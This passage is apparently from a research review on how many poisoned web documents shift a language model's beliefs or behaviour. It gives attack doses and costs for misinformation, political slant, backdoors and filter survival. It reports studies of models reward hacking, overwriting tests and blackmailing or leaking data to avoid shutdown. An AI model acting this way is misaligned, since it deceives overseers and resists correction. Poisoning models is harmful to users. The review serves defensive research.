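At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15% of theirs. In those two, a hundredfold difference in dose no longer had any clear effect. Shifts of one to three points are hard to tell from zero, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies and the published results include no margins of error.

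Part of the drop may come from the test, because base models answered questions laid out like the planted passages, whereas fine-tuned models answered in a chat format. Graf and colleagues also tried passages without labels marking the question and the answer. These moved the two largest base models by 17 and 18 points, nearly as much as the labelled ones, but after fine-tuning the shifts were +0.1 and −0.3. Passages with simple question-and-answer labels still produced shifts of two or three points after fine-tuning. The unlabelled result is probably more relevant to someone writing on the open web, since an ordinary product review has no such labels. However, the smallest model retained more from unlabelled passages than from labelled ones.

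### Vaccine misinformation and its cost

People argue much more fiercely about vaccines than about cars. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues at New York University put machine-written medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used training dataset that includes medical papers from PubMed. They generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. The journalist Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes their report that harmful content rose by 4.8% after they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation.

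That dose was 2,000 articles, which cost $5. The articles averaged about 500 tokens, as did the synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs. Those beliefs appeared across a range of document counts, and 2,000 is at the lower end of that range.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the increase was in harmful completions of adversarial prompts, and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The technology site TechSpot reported that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose, but this figure is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate. TechSpot also reported that the damage spread to medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover.

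Alber and colleagues extrapolated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles costing under $100. They multiplied the number of articles by 20 because the corpus is 20 times as large, which assumes that false articles must make up the same share of it. If vaccine claims behaved like a rare trigger, 2,000 articles might be enough for the larger model too. But if accurate medical text in the corpus counteracts the false claims, 40,000 is the better guess, because the amount of accurate text grows with the corpus. In either case, the cost is unlikely to deter an attacker.

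The study comes closer than the brand experiment to testing a contested claim, since medical papers directly contradict vaccine misinformation. But vaccine misinformation had long been common online, so the planted articles probably added to one side of an existing dispute. A rise in harmful content across many prompts also doesn't show that the model changed its answer to any particular question.

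Alber and colleagues propose a safeguard that checks a model's answers and does not change the training data. It compares the answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. This method requires an accepted record to compare answers with. Medicine has one for many questions, but no such record exists for whether Citroën makes a more comfortable car than Renault.

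### Political opinions from a few hundred examples

Political opinions have no accepted record either. Most of the evidence on them comes from fine-tuning, where small doses can have large effects.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on partisan answers to questions about a single subject, such as immigration or race. They scored each model from −1 to 1 by subtracting its share of left-leaning answers from its share of right-leaning ones. Both models leaned left before fine-tuning. After training on 1,000 right-leaning examples, GPT-3.5 moved by nearly the maximum of 2 points on some subjects. The change also carried over to subjects outside the training data. For instance, training on right-leaning answers about race made its answers about science lean strongly right. A hundred examples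 were enough to shift a model across subjects, and an effect remained when partisan examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data. GPT-4 wrote the examples and judged the results, although human annotators and two other models mostly agreed with its judgements.

Those examples were deliberately partisan. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that mentioned no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. One set of answers favoured free markets and fiscal restraint, and another set answered the same questions from a left-leaning position. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on either set also shifted in the same political direction on topics outside economics, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right with the first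 set and 0.17 to the left with the second. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, shifted by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

This effect weakened when Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained model remained significantly different from the original on only 2 of 10 topics. The number of planted examples had not changed, so their share of the training data seems to have mattered, probably for the same reason it did for the untriggered preference that Draganov and colleagues implanted. Chen and colleagues' result at 2% shows that dilution does not always remove a leaning, at least when the examples are openly partisan.

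Training can also change a model's political answers in unintended directions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 to support teams from the American South and another to support teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Their political answers changed, sometimes drastically, but mostly in the same way. Both copies became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. They may have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided, or become less coherent, as their confused explanations suggest. A researcher who trained only one copy could easily have mistaken its changed answers for political persuasion.

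All of these examples trained the model on answers in its role as an assistant. A web page seldom has that form, and an outsider normally cannot add to a developer's fine-tuning data. The form matters, since the conversations in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* influenced a practical task and the documents did not. Even the conversations affected a model's answers less as questions moved further from the original subject. The fine-tuning results are therefore better evidence of what a careless or dishonest developer could do than of what an outside writer could do.

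### Government media as further pretraining

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested political documents as people actually publish them. They further pretrained Llama-2-13b on articles from Chinese state-coordinated media, then asked it about China's leaders and institutions. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

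The number is within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents at which Slocum and colleagues' false beliefs appeared, but the two outcomes are not equivalent. This kind of comparison measures only which answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a slight but consistent change in tone would also score 80%. The study's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, shows that ordinary web text also made the answers more favourable, though less so than state-scripted articles. Some of the shift therefore came from something other than government messaging, perhaps the extra training on Chinese text in general. As in synthetic document finetuning, the model was also trained on the articles after its original pretraining, with no critical coverage mixed in.

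### When true and false versions compete directly

Testing how a model responds to directly contradictory claims requires control over the texts on both sides. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) used 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. The researchers continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about these facts written in many styles. Some texts gave the right answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one.

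When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, 55% to 64%. Typically, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Among the rest, false answers made up roughly a tenth when 10% of the texts were false, a little under half at 50%, and around four-fifths at 90% or more. These shares are not far from the proportions of false texts in the training data, as the toy model would predict.

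The models had presumably met the correct facts many times in pretraining, but this did surprisingly little to stop them from adopting false ones. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. Larger size did not help either, since the largest model gave false answers most often. Earlier training most likely had so little effect because the new texts came last and contained only the disputed facts, so only the true texts in the mixture reinforced what the models already knew. When every text was false, the models' preferences began to shift after only about 100,000 tokens.

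A second experiment avoids the problem of timing by training models from scratch. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) gave small models 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the models divided the probability almost evenly, and the largest, with 86 million parameters, gave 49% to the correct solution. When the errors were random, that model gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models did not favor it. A false claim may therefore be more likely to rival the correct one when all the documents supporting it make the same mistake. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that contradictions between documents weaken an implanted belief. Consistency does not explain everything, because the correct solution received about 56% of the probability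 when the errors followed a different but equally consistent rule.

If this proportional pattern held in ordinary pretraining, and 100,000 documents in a corpus disputed a claim, about 11,000 planted documents supporting the claim would make up a tenth of the discussion, and 100,000 would make up half.

Nobody appears to have tested that prediction on a heavily contested claim in pretraining from scratch. Churina and colleagues controlled the amount of opposing text exactly, but they started from finished models and trained them on no other text. Alber and colleagues used a realistic mixture of text but didn't vary the number of opposing documents, and little text opposed the brand comparisons that Graf and colleagues studied. An experiment that tests the prediction would keep the number of planted documents fixed, vary the number that contradict them, and repeat this at several model sizes.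 Without it, 250 documents is a poor estimate of what it would take to change a model's answer about a vaccine or a well-known politician, and the existing results suggest that the number needed rises with the amount of opposing text.

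## Changing how a model behaves with documents about AI

The web contains many documents about AI systems, including research papers, news reports, science fiction and arguments about whether to trust them. Developers usually shape an assistant's behaviour by training it on examples of good behaviour. But they also tell the assistant that it is an AI, so it may act on what it has learned about how AIs behave. If thousands of articles report that AI systems cheat on tests, a model may cheat more, even though none of the articles shows it how. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information from training that is not in its prompt.

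Nobody has changed a model's general behavior this way with anywhere near as few as 250 documents. The smallest set reported to shift even one broad value had about ten times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, and the largest had about 13,000 times as much.

### Documents about cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the test that a program is supposed to pass. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it more likely to reward hack (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They had a language model write two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other a world in which Claude never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking in similar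 vocabulary without demonstrating it.

The first set had 149.9 million tokens and the second had 92.3 million. The team trained several base models on one set or the other for three passes, with no other text mixed in. It then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a Claude Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. However, one of the larger models did not cheat more after the first set, and the smallest did not cheat less after the second.

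The documents had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning. After training on the first set, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 7.3% of responses, up from 0.5%, and this effect grew with model size. More blatant cheating stayed rare. The Haiku model tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

The full sets were probably larger than necessary. Changes appeared by the first checkpoint, after about 14 million tokens, and most of the change came within the first 59 million. Even so, the team called the volume of text a key limitation. It had also placed all the documents together at the end of pretraining, where they would be most prominent.

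Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour and left only small traces of the rest. One follow-up experiment suggests that some influence can remain hidden. Post-training had made reward-seeking reasoning rare in every model, but when the team later rewarded cheating, the models trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

### Discussion of AI in pretraining

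Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put such documents into pretraining itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a shorter stage with longer and higher-quality documents. They tested the models with 4,174 questions. Each question described an AI in a difficult situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered a choice between an aligned action, which served its developers' intentions, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them.

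Language models wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 of the questions, all about AIs in similar situations. The documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries. The AI made the aligned choice in half of them and the misaligned choice in the rest. Models given one of these two kinds throughout training received about 7.5 million documents, or 5.5 billion tokens, which made up 1% of their training text. Other models received only 500 million tokens, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

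| When the documents were added | Tokens (share of that stage) | Aligned documents: base model | Aligned documents: after post-training | Misaligned documents: base model | Misaligned documents: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion (1%) | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million (1%) | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
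| Extra stage at the end | 500 million (50%) | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

In the base models, 500 million tokens near the end of training had a larger effect than 11 times as many spread throughout. The effect of a set of documents is therefore hard to predict from its size without also knowing when the model trained on it. Web pages are normally spread throughout pretraining, and misaligned documents spread this way did little harm. After post-training, the model that had trained on them even chose the misaligned action less often than the model that had not. The team suggests that post-training may target bad behaviour more easily when the model is already familiar with it. But each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

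The aligned documents closely resembled the test questions, which might have inflated their effect. But they also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on the 1,503 questions for which the team had generated no documents. On those questions, misaligned documents spread throughout training had no effect.

Ordinary writing about AI also affects how a model behaves. When the team used a broad list of blocked terms to remove it from the training data, the base model's misaligned choices on the main questions fell from 45% to 31%. The list flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, or some 46 billion tokens, although this included material on fictional non-human villains. New documents about how AIs behave therefore add to a very large body of existing text.

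A larger replication found much weaker effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, or 340 million tokens. One copy received aligned documents, another received misaligned ones, and a third received neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

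On the original questions, the three copies scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, the averages did not differ significantly.

If stories about badly behaved AIs improve a model's behaviour as much as stories about well-behaved ones, the model is not simply imitating the AIs it has learned about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. It also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

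### The same fine-tuning with different results

Documents can also affect a model's behaviour indirectly, by changing what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a model specification, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

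In their simplest experiment, the researchers gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. One set attributed the preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed only the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the fine-tuning.

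The team then tested for more serious misconduct, using a scenario in which a model working as a company's email agent encountered evidence that it might be replaced and could prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The team trained models on documents that explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. Together, the two stages reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, far more than either stage did alone.

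Li and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning the documents could replace by keeping them at 41 million tokens and varying the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data for similar results. In Qwen3-32B, a large number of examples with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents. The team did not vary the number of documents, so this test does not show how few would have been enough.

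The method depends on a developer choosing both the documents and the examples. An outside writer could supply an explanation for a behaviour but couldn't ensure that the developer's examples fit it.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic has used similar documents to train its released models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. When a model had tools and faced an unfamiliar dilemma, it apparently treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

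The team therefore generated stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, although the stories were not written about blackmail or similar scenarios. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens, equivalent to 0.0005% of the Olmo 3 mix) to the constitution documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

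In an earlier test, Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 works of public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI. The rewritten works totaled 881 million tokens but improved the model's choices far less than direct descriptions of AIs in high-stakes situations did. They averaged about 170,000 tokens each, mostly about other characters and the plot, while Anthropic's stories averaged about 2,500 and narrated the AI's reasons for acting as it did. The models and tests also differed, so length may not explain the difference in results. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of their stories mattered.

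Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The team found that the quality of Claude's answers accounted for most of the effect.

### A belief that did not carry over

A model can pass many tests of belief without behaving as the belief would suggest. *Shallow Beliefs*, published in September 2026, shows this with reward hacking. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave more broadly, such as by deceiving users. Developers can prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. The model is then less likely to associate cheating with being a bad AI.

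Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. The synthetic documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. The model appeared to accept this view. It described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate, applied it to related tasks, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

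The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests to teach the model to cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had never trained on the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models' five runs. Inoculation prompting worked in the same setting. The documents had also increased misconduct on one of the evaluations before the model learned to cheat.

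A second set of about 19,000 documents, or 59 million tokens, worked as intended. The documents described AIs that reward hack as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After the model trained on them learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often, but learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. Pretraining had presumably already linked cheating with other bad behaviour, but not with a theory of ethics. This resembles the difference between a rare trigger and a contested claim, although here the competing text was in the model's original training, not in the new mixture. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and acknowledge that a larger or better-designed collection of documents might have overridden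 the old association.

Another September 2026 study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), had partial success by using an invented word to avoid existing associations. The team made up a word for a "quarantine" mode and trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to the documents, AIs may behave badly in this mode but behave normally outside it. After ordinary chat training, the team fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with a label saying that it was in quarantine mode.

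When the team removed the label, the model misbehaved in 17% of a broad range of tests, compared with 41% for a model that had seen the same labels but none of the documents. The method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the quarantine label brought back some of the bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting needed no special documents and was at least as effective overall. O'Brien and colleagues show that documents can influence what a model learns from harmful training, but the effect was unreliable even with 300 million tokens of documents.

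### Moving a belief into a finished model

Many of these experiments train a finished assistant on documents, while planted web pages enter before post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, published in October 2026, compared the two approaches and proposed a third, which they call grafting. They train a base model on the documents, calculate how its weights changed, and add that change to the finished assistant:

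grafted weights = assistant's weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before)

The comparison shows that some side effects come from training a finished assistant. After such training on documents about other subjects, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% with grafting and 1% in the unmodified assistant. In a separate experiment, a model that received the documents before post-training showed almost none of this confusion. Studies that train finished assistants may therefore mislead readers about what planted documents would do in pretraining.

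Post-training can also weaken a change in behavior. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on roughly a billion tokens, about half of them from documents about a constitution. Before post-training, the model never used blackmail in a test where an otherwise similar model did so 19% of the time. After chat fine-tuning, the rates were 31.5% for the model trained on these documents and 37% for the other. After reinforcement learning, they were 32.5% and 45%.

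When the team grafted the weight changes from training on the documents into the other model after post-training, blackmail fell to 1.2% after fine-tuning and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. The documents could therefore still control a finished assistant's behaviour, but most of their effect disappeared when post-training followed in the usual order. Grafting requires access to the weights, so the effect of an outside writer's documents would have to last through post-training.

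### No known minimum

Nobody has found the smallest number of documents that changes how a model generally behaves. Tice and colleagues, citing the 250-document result, leave the question of whether a fixed amount of data is enough to future research. In their experiments, misaligned choices usually reached their final level early in midtraining, so less data might have worked. In Anthropic's experiments with constitution documents, however, results kept improving as the collections grew, with no sign of levelling off.

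The smallest set of documents that worked in these studies targeted a single value, concern for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents (3 to 5 million tokens) that associated this concern with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassion towards animals. A copy trained on a similar number of example conversations, which contained much less text, scored 40%. The advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning, when the two copies scored 52.2% and 51.7%.

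The study also gives some evidence that models act on what they learn about systems like themselves. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared two sets of 5,400 documents, one saying that AI assistants naturally care about animals and the other promoting animal welfare without mentioning AI. The documents about AI had the stronger effect. The training also made a model more compassionate towards people, who did not appear in the documents, but did not significantly change its scores for power-seeking or willingness to accept correction. A few thousand documents may therefore be enough to shift one value temporarily in a small model, which is a much smaller change than altering its general conduct.

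The table compares these doses with that of the gibberish backdoor. The last column is based on one person writing 1,000 words a day, at about three-quarters of a word per token.

| Experiment | Tokens | Equivalent share of the Olmo 3 mix | Time for one person to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 250 documents | 0.42 million | 0.000007% | 10 months |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, about 3,000 documents | 3–5 million | 0.00005–0.00008% | 6–10 years |
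| Kutasov and colleagues, first set of stories | 14 million | 0.0002% | 29 years |
| Li and colleagues, scaling test | 41 million | 0.0007% | 84 years |
| Hu, Wright and colleagues | 92–150 million | 0.0016–0.0025% | 190–310 years |
| Jose and Stastny, about 56,000 documents | 200 million | 0.003% | 410 years |
| Tice and colleagues, late stages only | 500 million | 0.008% | 1,000 years |
| Tice and colleagues, about 7.5 million documents | 5.5 billion | 0.09% | 11,000 years |

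A person writing without a language model could match only the first three doses within an ordinary career. At the price Slocum and colleagues paid for their synthetic documents, generating 14 million tokens with a language model would cost less than $60, and generating 500 million would cost about $2,000.

It is less clear how these doses would scale to a much larger corpus. If the effect depends on the documents' share of the training text, matching the 1% that Tice and colleagues used throughout training would take 59 billion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, or about 80 million documents. If it depends on the number of documents, 7.5 million or fewer might be enough. Tice and colleagues cannot tell from their experiments which matters, because they trained models of only one size on a corpus of essentially fixed length.

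## What filtering and later training remove

All the counts so far are of documents that a model trained on, but someone who publishes on the open web controls only how many go online. Developers discard most of what crawlers collect, and later stages of training can weaken what the model learned from the rest. These losses vary widely. Machine rewriting removes gibberish and rare triggers far more reliably than it removes a plain claim in ordinary prose, and post-training has erased some planted behaviours while leaving others nearly intact.

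### From a public comment to the corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for comments on other people's web pages, one route into training data. They used saved pages from Common Crawl rather than live sites, replaced existing comments with short planted texts, and ran the pages through the same kind of text extraction and filtering that Olmo 3's developers used. The table applies their results to 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages.

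| Stage | Share that gets through | Attempts left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes simple rules on spam, length and repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%, so the whole calculation is

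inclusion probability = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

About one attempt in 740 succeeds, and 250 inclusions take roughly 190,000 attempts.

A comment's content has little effect on whether it survives filtering. The filters score whole pages, so a comment is generally kept or removed along with the page around it. The original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the planted ones. The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using earlier results as feedback, but survival did not improve significantly.

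The estimate is probably too high for an outsider acting alone. It counts every page with comments as open to new ones, although moderators and spam protection would block many new comments. In a separate count by the same team, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would raise the number of attempts to more than 800,000. The figures also come from one public set of filters, and the large AI companies do not publish theirs.

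At perhaps 50 tokens each, 250 of the planted comments contain about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Nobody has tested whether a model would learn anything from so little text scattered through pages about other things.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of web documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. This comparison overstates the threat. An attacker would have to try to post a comment on every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and each comment would be only a small part of a page, whereas a Wikipedia article is a whole document.

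The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on about 330,000 saved pages. Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Even when the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, the text it could extract from the slots included nothing an advertiser had written.

### Pages on the writer's own site

Someone who publishes on their own site doesn't need another site to accept comments, so the chance that a crawler visits the page replaces the 3.4%. The estimate for comments does not include this chance, because every page in the sample was already in Common Crawl. Text extraction should also cause fewer losses, since the tools aim to keep a page's main text.

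The document counts in *Olmo 3* allow a rough check on the 5.5%. About 15% of the crawled documents passed the simple rules and the language filter. After the developers removed duplicates, 9.7 billion documents were left, and about 33% of those (3.15 billion) went into the final mix. A page with no duplicates only had to pass the filters, so it would have had about a 5% chance of reaching the final mix. The agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, because both figures come from nearly the same filters.

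A page in English is more likely to survive filtering. Without the language filter, the estimate by Graf and colleagues rises from 5.5% to about 14%, or one page in seven, so getting 250 pages into the training data would take roughly 1,800 crawled pages. This assumes that English pages pass the other filters at the average rate, which may not be true.

An average over millions of sites can also mislead a single writer. Pages on one site usually share a layout, style and subject, so they tend to pass or fail the filters together. Olmo 3's developers also started with a blocklist of web addresses. A writer might therefore get nearly everything into the corpus or nothing, and not learn which.

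The quality filter measures style rather than truth. Olmo 3's developers trained it to distinguish chatbot answers and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, then used its scores to decide how often to repeat each page. In the example they give, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times. This process could therefore discard an accurate but clumsy page and repeat a clear explanation of something false.

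Few outside web pages reach midtraining, a later stage of training. Olmo 3's midtraining mix had 100 billion tokens, more than half from datasets its developers list as synthetic. It included about 18 million Common Crawl pages, or roughly one for every 170 in the pretraining mix. This stage matters because documents placed late in training had the largest effect for their size in Tice and colleagues' experiments on AI conduct.

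### Copies and rewrites

Publishing the same text many times achieves little, because developers remove duplicates. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, deleting exact copies cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-identical pages reduced it to 9.8 billion. Removing long passages that recurred across otherwise different pages then cut the remaining text by 14%.

Deduplication did not affect the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, because each was inside a different page. They tested only the removal of whole duplicate documents, so removing repeated passages might have caught longer comments. Neither method would remove thousands of separately written articles that make the same claim, which is roughly what synthetic document finetuning uses. A language model can write such articles cheaply.

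Rewriting is more selective in what it removes. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite between 257 and 310 documents for each of four attacks, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Share of documents in which it survived |
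|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of the user's prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| The content of those harmful answers | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same documents. The rewriting model usually kept the meaning of an answer but dropped the odd string meant to trigger it. A backdoor depends on an exact cue, so rewriting would be a strong defence against the attack that needed only 250 documents. At a 1.2% survival rate, an attacker would need more than 20,000 gibberish documents to get 250 through.

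A propagandist would lose only about a third of the planted claims. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so developers can't expect the rewriting model to remove a false claim unless they also ask it to check facts. The defence also covers only rewritten text, so any original pages left in the training data keep their triggers.

### Checking where text came from

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could sometimes be certain of getting material into a dataset, without guessing what a crawler would collect. Several image datasets were lists of web addresses from which each user downloaded the pictures anew, and some of those addresses had expired and were for sale. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. The researchers also estimated that well-timed edits could enter the saved copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles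 before volunteers reversed them. They searched two image datasets for signs of an attack through expired addresses and found none.

Both weaknesses have specific remedies. The makers of an image dataset can publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for every file, and users can reject any download that doesn't match. Six datasets adopted this. But harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Wikipedia could delay each saved copy and apply corrections that arrive in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

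A general web crawl has no original version to compare against and no volunteers to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggested that developers might trust only material that appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to plant false material on more sites, but the rule would also exclude an honest writer's new finding if it had not yet appeared on many sites.

Graf and colleagues propose narrower defenses, which they did not test. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive copies of a page to find text that visitors added later. These measures all address text that strangers add to someone else's site, so they would do nothing about misleading articles that an author openly publishes on a personal website.

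### Filters that search for planted text

Most research on detecting planted text uses fine-tuning data, and the results are mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes a test of filters on 100 planted examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most of the filters found none of the planted examples, and the best missed more than half. Draganov and colleagues found that even a language model given an exact description of how they had made their planted examples flagged fewer than 6% of them, although similar filters caught every example in a conventional backdoor dataset. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results across 19 attack set-ups from searching datasets of captioned images for patterns that many examples share. However, the method also removed harmless data from clean datasets and may not stop attackers who adapt to it.

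A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pretraining documents would delete about 39 million from the Olmo 3 mix in an attempt to remove 250 planted ones. An imperfect filter can still make an attack ten times as much work, so Hu and colleagues seem too strict when they argue that filters must catch nearly every planted document because so few may be enough. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes 90% of those planted, the attacker has to get 2,500 as far as the filter. The extra work is less of an obstacle when a language model writes the documents.

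### What earlier work found after post-training

Planted documents must next survive post-training to affect a finished chatbot. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave the first direct evidence on whether they can. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on helpful and harmless conversations, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. When planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, a trigger could still produce gibberish in up to 100% of responses. Models with more than a billion parameters also revealed more of their confidential instructions after a trigger than clean models did under a hand-written attack. Planted preferences and factual errors also survived post-training.

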